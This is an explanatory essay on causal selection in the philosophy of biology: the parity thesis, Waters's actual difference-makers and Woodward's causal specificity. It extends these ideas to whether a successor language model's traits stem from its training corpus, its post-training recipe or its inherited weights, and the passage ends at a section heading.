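# Causal specificity, the parity thesis and the traits of successor AI models

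## The parity thesis, causation by intervention, and how a successor model is made

The parity thesis, a claim in the philosophy of biology, holds that genes have no principled difference in causal role from the other causes of an organism's development, such as the contents of the egg cell, temperature or parental care. It comes from developmental systems theory, a loose family of views developed in the 1980s and 1990s, chiefly by Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. Its critics, chiefly the philosophers Ken Waters and James Woodward, accept that every trait has many causes but deny that those causes therefore all play the same kind of role.

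A similar question comes up about large language models, the AI systems that produce text. Developers keep replacing them, and each replacement, or successor model, has measurable behavioural tendencies, or traits, such as a political slant, frequent use of some word, or a readiness to agree with the user. The developer makes the successor using a training corpus, which is the text used for pretraining, and a post-training recipe, which is the instruction data, reward signals and settings applied afterwards. If the developer started from an earlier model, there are also inherited weights, the numerical parameters from which the new round of training began. Without any one of these, that model would not exist, and neither would its traits. So if the new model flatters its users, what justifies citing the recipe as the cause rather than the corpus?

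The philosophers discussed below wrote about organisms. This report extends their arguments to language models, and they are not responsible for that extension.

### Mill's problem of causal selection

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the difficulty in 1843, in the chapter *Of The Law Of Universal Causation* of *A System of Logic*. A man eats a certain dish and dies, and would not have died otherwise. People say that the dish killed him, but it did so only in combination with his bodily constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. For Mill, the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them".

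Mill also explained why people still single out one condition as the cause. The other conditions were states that might have lasted for years, whereas eating was an event, and the death followed once it had happened. People credit the last condition to arrive, much as they credit a chairman's casting vote, though it adds no more to the result than any other vote on the winning side. They don't follow even this habit consistently. When a stone sinks in water, they can equally well say that the cause is the earth, the stone's being near enough to the earth, or its being denser than water. They even blame a sentinel's absence when an army is taken by surprise. Mill concluded that the distinction between a cause and its conditions has no scientific ground, and called the way people draw it "capricious".

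Philosophers now call this choice causal selection. It means picking out some of the causes of an effect as the ones that explain it and leaving the rest as background. Mill's remark about the last arrival matters for AI models because post-training comes last. If a model has an odd habit after post-training, people will tend to blame the post-training for the same reason that they blame the dish. Post-training may be the cause, but the fact that it came last isn't evidence that it is.

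Most philosophers of science resist Mill's conclusion. Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, points out that if causal selection rests on whim, so does a good part of scientific explanation. According to *Causal selection in context*, Ross answers that scientists' interests determine what they want to explain or control, and the facts then determine which cause serves that aim. *Causal selection in context* questions whether these two steps are so separate, since what scientists set out to explain depends partly on the causes that their methods can already reach.

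That worry also applies to AI, because a university group can afford to fine-tune a small open model dozens of times, but hardly anybody outside the big developers can repeat the pretraining of a large one. Published experiments therefore probably vary recipes much more often than corpora, and a reader who counted papers could easily conclude that recipes account for most of a model's traits.

### The parity thesis, weak and strong

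In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), Oyama argued for "a view of causality that gives formative weight to all necessary influences", because none of them suffices alone. Griffiths and Gray sharpened the point in 1994. They saw a basic symmetry between the role of genes and the roles of other resources, such as the maternal cytoplasm (the material of the egg outside its nucleus) and a child's exposure to language. They accepted that these resources do different things, but wrote that "there is nothing that divides the resources into two fundamental kinds" (quoted in Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity*, 2021).

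*Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann 2012) distinguishes seven senses of the parity thesis, ranging from weak to strong.

The weak thesis, which Stegmann calls interactionism, is that genetic and non-genetic factors are both causally necessary for development. Nobody in biology denies this. Oyama knew that, and imagined an exasperated reader complaining that she was beating a dead horse. She replied that people can agree that both matter and still separate genes from everything else and give them a privileged place.

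The strong thesis is that genes and other factors do not differ in their causal contributions at all. Marcel Weber, who gave it the name in 2005, described it as "no causal role difference whatsoever". Taken at its word it is false. When a cell copies its DNA, the old strand serves as a template that fixes the order of the bases in the new one, while an enzyme, the polymerase, joins the bases together whichever they are. Those are different jobs. Griffiths and a co-author, Knight, had already disowned the strong thesis in 1998 as a straw man. (Anyone who goes on to read Weber should know that the "weak version" there is not interactionism. It is a thesis in between, on which causal roles do differ but genes form no separate category of cause.)

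One reading of the parity thesis is a truism and another is false, so the live dispute is about the readings in between. Waters took parity to be Mill's doctrine applied to the cell, on which the factors do different things but are all equally causes, and singling one out marks no objective difference between them. Griffiths and Stotz, in *Developmental Systems Theory as a Process Theory*, reject that reading. They treat parity as primarily a rule of reasoning: if a feature is supposed to make genes important, it must make anything else that has it important too. They credit Oyama with finding repeated breaches of this rule, in which theorists gave a feature great weight in genes, ignored it in non-genetic factors, and switched to another feature once the first turned out to be common. Oyama, in *Causal Democracy and Causal Contributions in Developmental Systems Theory* (2000), likewise denied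 that causal symmetry is either a platitude about multiple influences or a refusal to draw useful distinctions.

Stegmann objects that the phrase "on a par" is too coarse to evaluate by itself, and this seems right. But it is a weaker objection to parity as a rule of reasoning than to parity as a thesis about the world. Someone using the rule need not specify the respect in which causes are equal, because the opponent does so each time by proposing a feature that only genes are supposed to have. Each proposed feature has to be examined separately, so the rule cannot give a single result that settles the matter for good.

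Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sorts the proposals by kind. Some defenders of genes drop the metaphysical claim and say only that gene-centred research has been productive. Others look for a sense of "information" that applies only to DNA. Waters and Woodward answer the parity thesis directly by looking for objective differences among causes. Waters separates actual difference-makers, which actually vary in a given population and account for actual variation in the effect there, from causes that would make a difference only if they varied. Woodward points to causal specificity, the degree to which many different states of a cause lead to many different states of the effect. Griffiths and Stotz reply that the specificity of an outcome is itself distributed over several causes. To judge these arguments, one first needs to understand the theory of causation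 that Waters and Woodward share.

### Causation by intervention

In Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), causes and effects are variables, things that can take different values. X is a cause of Y, in given background conditions, if an intervention that changed X would change Y. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y only through X.

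Suppose a gardener wonders whether watering keeps a geranium alive. X is whether the plant gets water, and Y is whether it is alive in a month. Looking round the neighbourhood will not settle it, even if the watered geraniums are all thriving, because people who remember to water may also be people who choose a sunny window. The gardener has to intervene, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for doing it properly. In terms of the geranium they come to this:

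- The gardener's decision must be the only thing that settles whether the plant gets water, so no rain can reach it.
- The decision must not affect the plant by some other route. A watering can with fertiliser in it would ruin the test.
- Nothing that affects the plant's survival by another route may lie behind the decision. A gardener who waters only the plants that already look strong learns nothing.
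- The other causes of survival must stay as they were, so the pot does not move.

If watered plants then live and dry ones die, watering is a cause of survival. The size of the effect is a difference between two settings of X:

E(Y | do(X = x), B) − E(Y | do(X = x′), B)

Here E is the average value of Y, and B stands for the background conditions. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody set the value of X and did not merely observe it. The formula includes B because the effect of X can depend on the background conditions. The daily litre of water that saves a geranium in July may rot its roots in January, so we can say how much watering matters only for a given time and place.

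A geranium kept in a cupboard dies even with plenty of water, so light is also a cause of its survival. Soil, warmth and carbon dioxide pass the same test. Omissions can pass too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, since watering it would have changed the outcome. By that standard, the same failure by a neighbour who had a key is also a cause. Woodward's test separates causes from correlations well, but it does not rank the causes. Anything without which the effect would not have happened passes. *Causal selection in context* observes that, on a minimal interventionism, no effect has a single cause. This is Mill's problem in more exact terms.

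Stating the exact contrast to be explained rules out many background conditions. Ross gives the example of a guinea pig with a brown coat. If the question is why the coat is brown rather than black, a gene may be the answer. Oxygen is not, because removing it affects whether the animal is alive or dead, not whether its coat is brown or black.

The interventionist test does not always single out one cause. Ross allows that temperature would also count as a cause if changing it changed the coat. Stegmann gives a subtler case from the copying of DNA. When the cell adds an adenine at some point rather than another base, this depends equally on the template, which has a thymine there, and on the chemical rule that pairs thymine with adenine. Biologists cite the template and not the rule, and Stegmann suggests this is because templates vary from place to place while the rule never does. If that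 is right, biologists select causes on a principle, though perhaps one that serves our interests.

When we explain why a language model's refusals are polite rather than curt, we can leave out the electricity supply, as we did oxygen. We still have to consider the corpus, the recipe and the inherited weights, because changing any of them might plausibly have changed the tone. How it would have done so depends on what each of them does in training.

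### From corpus to finished model

A language model is a set of numbers called weights, commonly many billions of them. Training a model means adjusting its weights. A computer uses the weights to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Pretraining normally begins with random ones. The computer takes a passage from the corpus, works out what probability the model gives to the token that really comes next, and computes a penalty:

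loss = −log₂ p(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for one to which it gave a probability of one in a thousand. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over possibly trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with four more questions, because the corpus also includes exam papers.

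Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by another model. The developer then runs much the same procedure on this far smaller collection, typically computing the loss only on the response. After this, the model answers questions, roughly in the manner of the examples.

Reinforcement learning does not require an example to copy. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and a reward signal scores them. The score may come from a second model that the developer has trained on people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An update to the model then makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the others less probable. This process bears on the parity question because it can reward only responses that the model already produces at least occasionally.

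Developers repeat these stages, change their order, and often mix instruction data into the last part of pretraining, so the line between corpus and recipe is partly a matter of convention. Developmental systems theorists are familiar with the same claim about the line between genes and environment.

The causes also form a chain. The corpus affects a trait only through the weights that pretraining produces, and post-training then changes those weights. So an experimenter who swaps one set of starting weights for another also swaps everything upstream of them, including the corpus, any earlier recipe, and the initial random numbers. This can be a good intervention on the weights, but it is a poor one on the corpus unless the two sets of weights have the same history in every other respect.

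Woodward's test is in one way easier to apply to models than to geraniums, because a developer can copy a set of weights exactly, change one thing and run the rest of the training again. It still takes several runs to distinguish a real effect from chance variation in starting points and data order. Comparing finished models from two companies is harder, since their corpora, training recipes and network designs all differ at once. These differences may also share a cause. A company that wants a cautious model may both filter the corpus for caution and reward caution in training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

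### Two kinds of successor

A successor model is one that a developer makes either from an earlier model or as a replacement for it, and these are different procedures.

A developer may load the earlier model's weights and continue training, either going straight to a new round of post-training on the old base model or doing more pretraining first. The successor then starts with whatever earlier training left in the weights, including tendencies that nobody intended or has measured. Further training may remove these tendencies or leave them unchanged.

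The developer may instead pretrain from new random weights, often with a different network design. No weights pass from the old model to the new one, but the developer can reuse the filtered corpus, instruction data, reward signals and settings, along with text that the old model generated. The developer puts some of that text into the training data on purpose, and some gets in because the web now contains so much of it. The old model can also score the new one's responses. A trait of the predecessor can reach the successor, but only through data or scores.

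Weights correspond poorly to genes, and the other influences on a model correspond poorly to an environment. When a developer continues training an existing model, the successor starts with all the changes its predecessor acquired in training, whereas no animal starts with all the changes its parents acquired in life. A model that a developer pretrains afresh gets from its predecessors only what Griffiths and Stotz call exogenetic inheritance, the resources that parents pass on by means other than the genome and its chemical marks. It is more like a chick that learned its song from foster parents. Only the form of the argument about causes carries over from biology, and that argument doesn't require deciding which part of a model is the DNA.

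Developers often do not say which procedure they used, and readers cannot infer it from a version number. The procedure determines which causes there are to compare. A model pretrained afresh has no inherited weights, but its random starting weights are among the causes. They pass Woodward's test if a different draw would have given a slightly different model, but they are unlikely to satisfy anyone as an explanation of a political slant.

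### The strong claim for models

The crude version of parity fails for models, as it does for cells, because different causes do different jobs. A corpus supplies text to predict, for example, while a reward signal supplies scores. The most defensible form of the strong claim accepts that the corpus, the recipe and the inherited weights contribute in different ways, but denies that any principled difference in causal role sets one of them apart as the cause that settles which traits a successor has. It holds that at least one of the others will also have any feature proposed as the mark of that cause, to a comparable degree, for some traits. For a model pretrained afresh, the claim is the same, except that material from earlier models replaces the inherited weights.

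The parity thesis allows for large differences between factors in particular cases. In one family of models, the recipe may account for nearly all of one trait and the corpus for nearly all of another. A defender of parity can accept both results, just as Griffiths and Knight accepted that DNA and chemical gradients in the egg have different roles. The thesis rules out a general division in which one factor is always instructive, meaning that it determines which outcome occurs, and the others are only permissive, meaning that they allow some outcome to occur.

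Removing a factor entirely cannot show how specifically it controls a trait. A model without pretraining has no political slant or favourite words because it cannot produce sentences at all, just as a guinea pig without oxygen develops no traits because it dies. A more informative experiment replaces one corpus with another of similar size and quality, or one training recipe with another, while keeping everything else fixed, and records how the trait changes. Ideally it tests more than two versions of each factor, since testing only two cannot show whether the factor could give the trait a third value.

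The qualifier "for some traits" makes the claim too vague to refute unless both sides name the trait, the range of models and the proposed feature before they look at the results. There is also a weak argument for parity, which infers that the recipe and the starting weights must always share the credit because rewards can only act on responses that the starting model sometimes gives. The inference is weak because a starting model might occasionally give every kind of response, polite and curt, left and right. Its weights would then make all the outcomes possible without strongly favouring any, and the reward alone might determine which one prevails.

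## Eye colour in fruit flies: Waters's actual difference-makers

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) replies to the parity thesis by arguing that biologists are right to single out genes when genes are what actually differs, as, for example, with eye colour in laboratory fruit flies. By the same reasoning, if every model in a comparison started from the same weights, those weights cannot be what makes some models polite and others curt, even if they contributed a great deal to each one.

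### Purple eyes and red eyes

Between about 1910 and 1930, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his co-workers worked out the rules of inheritance by breeding the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* illustrates their reasoning with a mutant that had purple eyes instead of the normal red. A fly has two copies of the relevant gene, one from each parent. Each copy is one of two forms, or alleles, normal or purple, and only a fly with two purple copies has purple eyes. When Morgan's collaborators crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes. The females had only normal copies and the males only purple ones, so every offspring got one of each. If these offspring mate with one another, about a quarter of the next generation will get two purple copies and have purple eyes.

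This explains which flies have purple eyes without explaining how a fly makes an eye. The explanation would work even if nobody knew what genes are made of. Red pigment production involves many genes and several branching pathways, and a starved fly produces no pigment at all. But if the red-eyed and purple-eyed flies had the same food, temperature and other genes, those factors cannot account for the difference in eye colour.

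The principle behind this, which Waters stated in 1994 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that differences in a gene cause uniform differences in a trait in particular genetic and environmental contexts. People tend to forget the part about contexts. In flies with another mutation that leaves the eyes white, replacing a purple copy with a normal one would make no visible difference.

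### "The" difference-maker and "a" difference-maker

Waters turned the geneticists' reasoning into a definition, using Woodward's account of causation. Let X be a possible cause, Y an effect and p a population. X is *the* actual difference-maker for Y in p if four conditions hold:

- X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
- Y actually differs among the individuals in p.
- X continues to cause Y across the values that the other variables take in p.
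- The actual differences in X fully account for the actual differences in Y.

"Fully account" here means three things. Individuals with the same X must have the same Y. Giving everyone in the population the X value of some one member must remove the differences in Y. And there must be no other variable Z for which giving some individuals a value already found in the population would change anyone's Y.

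Suppose a stock of flies contains both eye colours, and the flies differ in one gene but in nothing else that affects eye colour. X is whether a fly has two purple copies of that gene. Flies with the same value of X have the same eye colour. If we gave every fly two purple copies, they would all have purple eyes. Exchanging anything else between flies would not change their eye colour, since they are alike in everything else that affects it. The gene is therefore the actual difference-maker for eye colour in this stock.

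In most populations, differences in Y have more than one cause, and Waters has a weaker notion for these cases. X is *an* actual difference-maker if it causes Y over at least part of the range of conditions found in the population and partially accounts for the differences in Y. X partially accounts for them if giving one or more individuals another member's value of X would change at least one individual's value of Y. *Explaining Individual Differences* (Ward 2023) illustrates this with skin damage from the sun. People differ in their time outdoors, melanin and sunscreen use, and each of these is an actual difference-maker. The total ultraviolet radiation that the sun emits also causes skin damage, but it is the same for everyone. It is therefore only a potential difference-maker, a cause that would make a difference if it varied but accounts for none of the actual variation.

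This gives a better reason for singling out some causes than the one Mill found in ordinary habits. Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, considers a match that lights when somebody strikes it. The other matches in the box were just as dry and had just as much oxygen, but they did not light. Striking is singled out because it made the difference among those matches, not because it happened to come last.

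The condition about rivals is best read as exempting the links in the causal chain between X and Y. The purple allele affects eye colour through a protein, so flies that differ in the allele also differ in the protein, and supplying a purple-eyed fly with the normal protein would presumably give it red eyes. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the protein a rival to the gene, and the gene is no longer *the* difference-maker. Without the exemption, a training corpus could never be the actual difference-maker for a model's trait either, because a different corpus always produces different pretrained weights.

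### From the eye to the cell

Developmental systems theorists could accept the fly case and still say that inside the cell DNA is one necessary ingredient among many, so Waters applied the definition there too. A bacterium makes many different RNA molecules, copying each from a stretch of its DNA. Take these molecules as the population and the order of their bases as the effect. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, is a cause because there would be no RNA without it, and a sufficiently different enzyme might produce different sequences. But *Causal selection in context* explains that a bacterium uses the same polymerase for all its RNA, so the actual differences between the molecules come from the DNA rather than the polymerase. In the next step, when the cell makes proteins, the sequence of the RNA is the actual difference-maker. Considering each step separately also avoids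 treating RNA and DNA as competing causes.

The conclusion of this argument is more modest than the eye-colour example might suggest. Weber reports Frédérique Théry's objection that the parity thesis concerns the development of whole organisms, while the discussion had moved to the making of proteins. Weber answers that making proteins is part of development, so whatever has a special role in making proteins also has one in development. That is true, but it leaves open how far the special role extends. For example, a gene may account for every difference between two proteins but only a small part of the difference in height between two adults.

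The bacterial result also doesn't hold for animals, plants and fungi. Their cells first make a long RNA copy of a gene, then cut pieces out and join up the rest, a process called splicing. They can often do this in several ways, so the same DNA can produce different finished RNA molecules, and a change in the molecules that control splicing would change the product. DNA is therefore only one of the actual difference-makers, along with those molecules. To keep DNA special, Waters had to add that it is the most causally specific of them. A cause is more specific the more outcomes it can select.

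Weber notes that this addition concerns the sequences DNA could have, not only those it actually has in the cell. The account therefore loses some of its original appeal, which rested on the differences that actually occur.

### Northcott's objection

A population does not choose itself. Somebody decides to ask about the flies in these bottles, or the RNA in this cell, and a sceptic may suspect that human interests have slipped back in with that decision. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, made this suspicion precise by laying out Waters's argument in steps:

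1. Once we have picked an actual difference in a given population, the facts alone determine its actual difference-maker.
2. Picking an actual difference in a population is just specifying an effect.
3. Our interests help to determine which effect we specify, but that does not make the cause of that effect depend on our interests.
4. So the facts alone determine whether a cause is an actual difference-maker.
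5. The line between actual difference-makers and other causes often coincides with the line between "the" cause and the background conditions.
6. So the parity thesis is often false.

Northcott accepts every premise except the second. Causal claims in Woodward's theory involve contrasts, such as having one allele rather than another, or having some supporting protein rather than lacking it. Both contrasts can make a difference to a fly's eye colour. In Morgan's kind of stock, however, flies differ in which allele they have, but none lack the protein. By restricting attention to that stock, we admit the contrast between alleles and exclude the one involving the protein. We therefore specify an effect and also help determine which variations in the causes count.

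Northcott restates the point in terms of ranges of values. On Woodward's theory, a causal relation holds over a certain range, as Hooke's law holds for a spring until it is stretched too far. A population covers only some of the combinations of values that the variables could take. An actual difference-maker is a cause whose range overlaps with those combinations, and where they overlap depends on which population we choose.

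Waters had anticipated a simpler version of this objection, that the choice of an actual difference is a matter of interest. Waters replied in 2007 that this charge "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". A doctor's choice to study asthma and not eczema doesn't make the causes of asthma a matter of choice. This answers the simpler objection, but Northcott quotes the reply in full and argues that it presupposes the disputed premise, since it works only if choosing a population changes nothing but the effect.

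Northcott is right on that premise. The effect in the fly case is eye colour, and we can hold it fixed while changing the population. If a technician bred a genetically uniform stock and then withheld the supporting protein from half of it, the protein would be the actual difference-maker and the gene only a potential one.

Conceding this loses Waters fairly little against Mill. Speed is relative too, and we can choose whether to measure a train's speed against the platform or against another train, but the answer in each case is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we have named the flies, our interests can't make the protein account for their differences. Northcott responds that this is nothing new, because any theory that builds contrasts into causation makes causes a matter of fact once somebody has fixed the contrasts. That is a fair comment on originality, but there is still an objective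 difference between two causes of the same trait in the same population, which is more than Mill allowed.

Waters's answer achieves much less against the parity thesis as developmental systems theorists defend it. Actual difference-making is compatible with their rule that a feature must count equally wherever it occurs. Baxter (2019), defending Waters in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, points out that the definition applies to any variable that meets its conditions, whether or not it is a gene. Critics therefore cannot use non-genetic difference-makers as counterexamples to the definition, but the definition by itself cannot give genes a unique status.

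Phenylketonuria is a real case in which the actual difference-maker changes with the population. People with the disease cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food, because of mutations in a single gene. Among people on an ordinary diet, those mutations account for who becomes ill. Among people with the mutations, how severe the symptoms are depends closely on how much phenylalanine they eat, so doctors treat the disease with a restricted diet. *Causal selection in context* observes that biologists nonetheless call it a genetic disease. Where both the gene and the diet vary, both are actual difference-makers, so Waters's distinction cannot by itself explain the label.

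### When nothing varies

There are also cases in which biologists pick out a nucleic acid as the cause although its sequence does not vary. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA to an extract of broken cells. This RNA, poly-U, contained only one of the four bases, uracil, repeated over and over, and it led the extract to make a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. The experiment began the deciphering of the genetic code. Stegmann objected that some of the trials involved no variation in sequence at all, and yet the scientists treated the RNA as what determined the product. Weber adds a natural case. Reticulocytes, the immature cells that turn into red blood cells, make only haemoglobin, so their genes and RNA would not count as actual difference-makers either. (The case is a little less clean than that, since haemoglobin contains two kinds of protein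 chain and each has its own RNA.)

Waters could reply, as Baxter notes, that the relevant population need not be the one in the test tube, because an experiment can stand for organisms outside the laboratory, whose sequences do vary. For reticulocytes, Weber suggests Waters could say that if every cell were like them, nobody would have reason to give genes a special role. Waters had already accepted that if all DNA and RNA had the same sequence, we might well regard it as a scaffold on which cells assemble the one protein they can make, and nobody would talk about genetic information.

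The reply deals with the examples, but if we may look beyond the poly-U trials to a wider population in which RNA varies, we may usually do the same for any other cause that turns out to be uniform. The definition has no rule for choosing the relevant wider population, so Northcott's objection returns. Weber prefers to drop the requirement of actual variation and consider variation that natural processes could bring about without killing the organism.

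Waters's view of which differences matter may be too narrow for laboratory biology. Transfer RNA molecules bring amino acids to the growing protein, and each kind brings a particular one. Waters held that biologists have no interest in what would happen if these assignments were different, unless different ones have existed or are likely to. Baxter replies with work from Peter Schultz's laboratory, where researchers engineered transfer RNA that inserts an artificial amino acid at a chosen place in a protein, inside living cells. Building the variant turned a potential difference-maker into an actual one in those cells. Everything about a language model is artificial in this way, so calling a corpus only a potential difference-maker may just mean that nobody has yet paid to train a model on a different one.

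Ward raises the opposite difficulty, where the effect varies while the cause stays the same. In 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw the dress as blue and black and others as white and gold. They disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about the lighting, and these assumptions are an actual difference-maker. But the photograph is also unusual in that its colours lie mostly along the line from blue to yellow, much like those of natural daylight. When Karl Gegenfurtner and colleagues shifted the colours towards pink and green, the disagreement almost disappeared. The photograph's colours therefore help to explain why people disagreed, even though they were not an actual difference-maker, since everyone had been looking at the same photograph.

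Ward therefore proposes a different test for explaining variation: X is a cause of variation in Y if some intervention on X would reduce the variance of Y in the population, with the distribution of the other variables outside the chain from X to Y held as it was. The variance is

Var(Y) = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n

where yᵢ is the value for individual i, ȳ is the average and n is the number of individuals. A uniform cause can pass this test. Ward's proposal does not show that Waters misdefined actual difference-makers, and Ward does not claim that it does. It does show that a factor which fails Waters's definition may still be part of the reason why a population varies.

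### Three models, two corpora, two recipes

An invented example shows how this applies to language models. A developer has two training corpora, C1 and C2, and two post-training recipes, R1 and R2, and has trained three models. The two C1 models share a base model. The C2 base model started from the same random weights as the C1 base model and differs only in its corpus. Repeating a training run gives the same result.

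| Corpus | Recipe | Does the model flatter users? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | R1 | No |
| C1 | R2 | Yes |
| C2 | R2 | No |

The two models trained on C1 differ only in their recipes, and only one of them flatters. If the developer had used the same recipe for both, they would have behaved alike, so the recipe is *the* actual difference-maker for flattery between them. The corpus is a potential difference-maker, because the third model shows that replacing C1 with C2 under recipe R2 would have removed the flattery. It is not an actual one here, because both models were trained on C1. Even if the developer had tried fifty recipes on the C1 base model, the corpus would not have varied, so a study of that design could not find it to be an actual difference-maker, however strongly it affects flattery.

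Of the two models that share recipe R2, again only one flatters, but this time the difference lies in the corpus. The corpus is *the* actual difference-maker, and the recipe is only a potential one. The pretrained weights also differ, but they are not a rival difference-maker, because the corpus has its effect through them. Different random starting weights would have been a rival, so the example holds them fixed.

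So one person can say that the recipe caused a model's flattery, another can say that the corpus did, and both can be right, because they are comparing it with different models. This illustrates Northcott's point, and it suggests that anyone who names the cause of a model's trait should also name the models they are comparing it with.

If we pool all three models, neither factor fully accounts for the variation in flattery. The two R2 models share a recipe but behave differently, and the two C1 models share a corpus but behave differently. Each factor still accounts for part of the variation. Giving the C1–R1 model recipe R2 would make it start flattering, and giving the C1–R2 model corpus C2 would make it stop. The recipe and the corpus are each *an* actual difference-maker, and we can't tell from the definition which matters more.

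The table also lacks a row, because nobody has trained a model on C2 with recipe R1. If that model would not flatter, then flattery requires the combination of C1 and R2, and the developer can prevent it by changing either one. If it would flatter, then changing either one stops the C1–R2 model from flattering, but changing both brings the flattery back. The recipe and the corpus would each be *an* actual difference-maker in both cases, so Waters's definition does not distinguish the two cases, although a developer would want to know which one is true.

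By Ward's test, the corpus counts as a cause of the variation between the two C1 models even though they share it. If flattery counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the variance between the models is one quarter. If the developer remade the flattering model with C2, it would stop flattering, and the variance would fall to zero. A more demanding test would replace the corpus for both models, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues altered the photograph for all their viewers. The result of that test depends on the missing model.

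When people ask why a successor differs from its predecessor, they have already picked a population of two: the old model and the new one. This removes much of the arbitrariness that worried Northcott, though not all of it, because they could have compared the new model with a different one. Comparing only two models can also hide causes. Suppose that the old model was C1–R1 and the new one is C2–R2. Neither flatters, so flattery does not vary between them and has no actual difference-maker. Yet the new recipe would have introduced flattery if the developer had kept the old corpus. Someone who tested only these two models would have no reason to suspect the recipe until the developer used it on a corpus more like C1 and the resulting model flattered.

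## The radio dial and the switch: Woodward's causal specificity

A radio's on–off switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, so both are causes by the interventionist test. But the switch only lets the listener turn the sound on or off, while the dial lets them choose among many stations. In 2010 Woodward used this difference in control to explain causal specificity. Waters had already turned to specificity for cases in which several things in a cell were actual difference-makers at once.

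The dial and the switch are equally necessary, since a listener hears nothing if either is broken. They differ in specificity, which is about what would happen if somebody changed the cause, whether or not anybody ever does. A dial left on one station for ten years would still bring in the others if somebody turned it.

### From Lewis's influence to Woodward's condition

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who was trying to explain what makes one event a cause of another. On a simple theory, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. The simple theory therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

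In 2000 Lewis proposed looking at slightly different versions of each throw. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have broken a little earlier or into different pieces. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no such difference. On Lewis's definition, one event influences another if a substantial range of slight changes to how the first happened would have led to corresponding changes in how the second happened. The changes have to be small, as Weber explains, because large ones remove the contrast between the two throws. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have broken the bottle.

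Woodward already had a test for causes and wanted to distinguish among the causes that pass it. This meant replacing Lewis's events with variables and dropping the requirement that the changes be small. Woodward called the resulting condition INF. It holds between a cause C and an effect E to the extent that:

- C and E each have a number of possible states.
- Each state of C reliably leads to one state of E.
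- Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E.
- Most states of E have some state of C that produces them.

These relations must hold when somebody intervenes on C. In the ideal case, each state of the cause produces a different state of the effect, and every state of the effect can be produced by some state of the cause. A good radio dial comes close, because most stations are somewhere on the dial, though two neighbouring positions may bring in the same one. If one position brought in jazz on some days and news on others, the listener would lose control over what they heard, however many positions the dial had.

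Weber points out that specificity varies both with the number of states the cause and effect can take and with how close the mapping between them is to one-to-one. An ordinary light switch has a perfect one-to-one mapping but only two states, so it is still less specific than a radio dial.

DNA copying shows the same contrast. Stegmann (2014), in *Causal control and genetic causation*, applies INF to one position in the new strand. Each of the four possible bases at the matching position in the old strand leads the cell to add a different base. The polymerase is either present or absent, which determines whether the cell adds a base but not which of the four it adds.

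The mapping is slightly further from one-to-one when the cell makes a protein. The cell reads messenger RNA, the RNA copy of a gene, in groups of three bases called codons, and most codons stand for an amino acid. About 61 codons stand for only 20 standard amino acids, so some stand for the same one. As Baxter notes, UUU and UUC both stand for phenylalanine. INF allows this much overlap, because changing the RNA still gives control over an enormous number of proteins.

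### One cause, one effect

Woodward discussed another sense of specificity, in which a cause is specific if it has only one effect of the relevant kind and that effect has only one cause. Smoking is far from specific in this sense, because it damages the heart as well as the lungs, and lung cancer has other causes.

A cause can be specific in one sense and not the other. A radio dial might give fine control over the station but also change the volume and reset the clock. It would satisfy INF for the station, but nobody could use it to change only the station. Similarly, rewarding brief answers might give a developer fine control over the length of a model's replies while also making the model ruder.

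Causes with many effects can still be important. Weber's *Coherent Causal Control* gives the example of insulin, which makes organs take up glucose, makes the liver and muscles store it, promotes fat production and slows fat breakdown. On this account, insulin is important because these effects fit together and put the body into a state for storing energy. It would make no biological sense for one hormone to speed up both the production and the breakdown of fat. Perhaps some training recipes work more like insulin than like a dial, changing a dozen habits at once that together make up a recognisable manner. Applying INF to one trait at a time would not show how those changes fit together.

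### Stability and proportionality

Woodward distinguished specificity from two other features of causal relations. One is stability, the range of background conditions in which a relation holds. Striking a match lights it in dry air, but not where there is too little oxygen. A relation can be very specific without being very stable. For example, the radio dial has no effect on what we hear when the radio is off.

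Proportionality concerns how we describe the cause. Weber says the description should include all and only the information relevant to the effect. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was scarlet would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a crimson card. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue card. The proportionate cause is that the card was red. Similarly, if a model writes "colour" instead of "color", the proportionate cause may be the share of British text in the training corpus, not the whole corpus.

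### How far specificity answers the parity thesis

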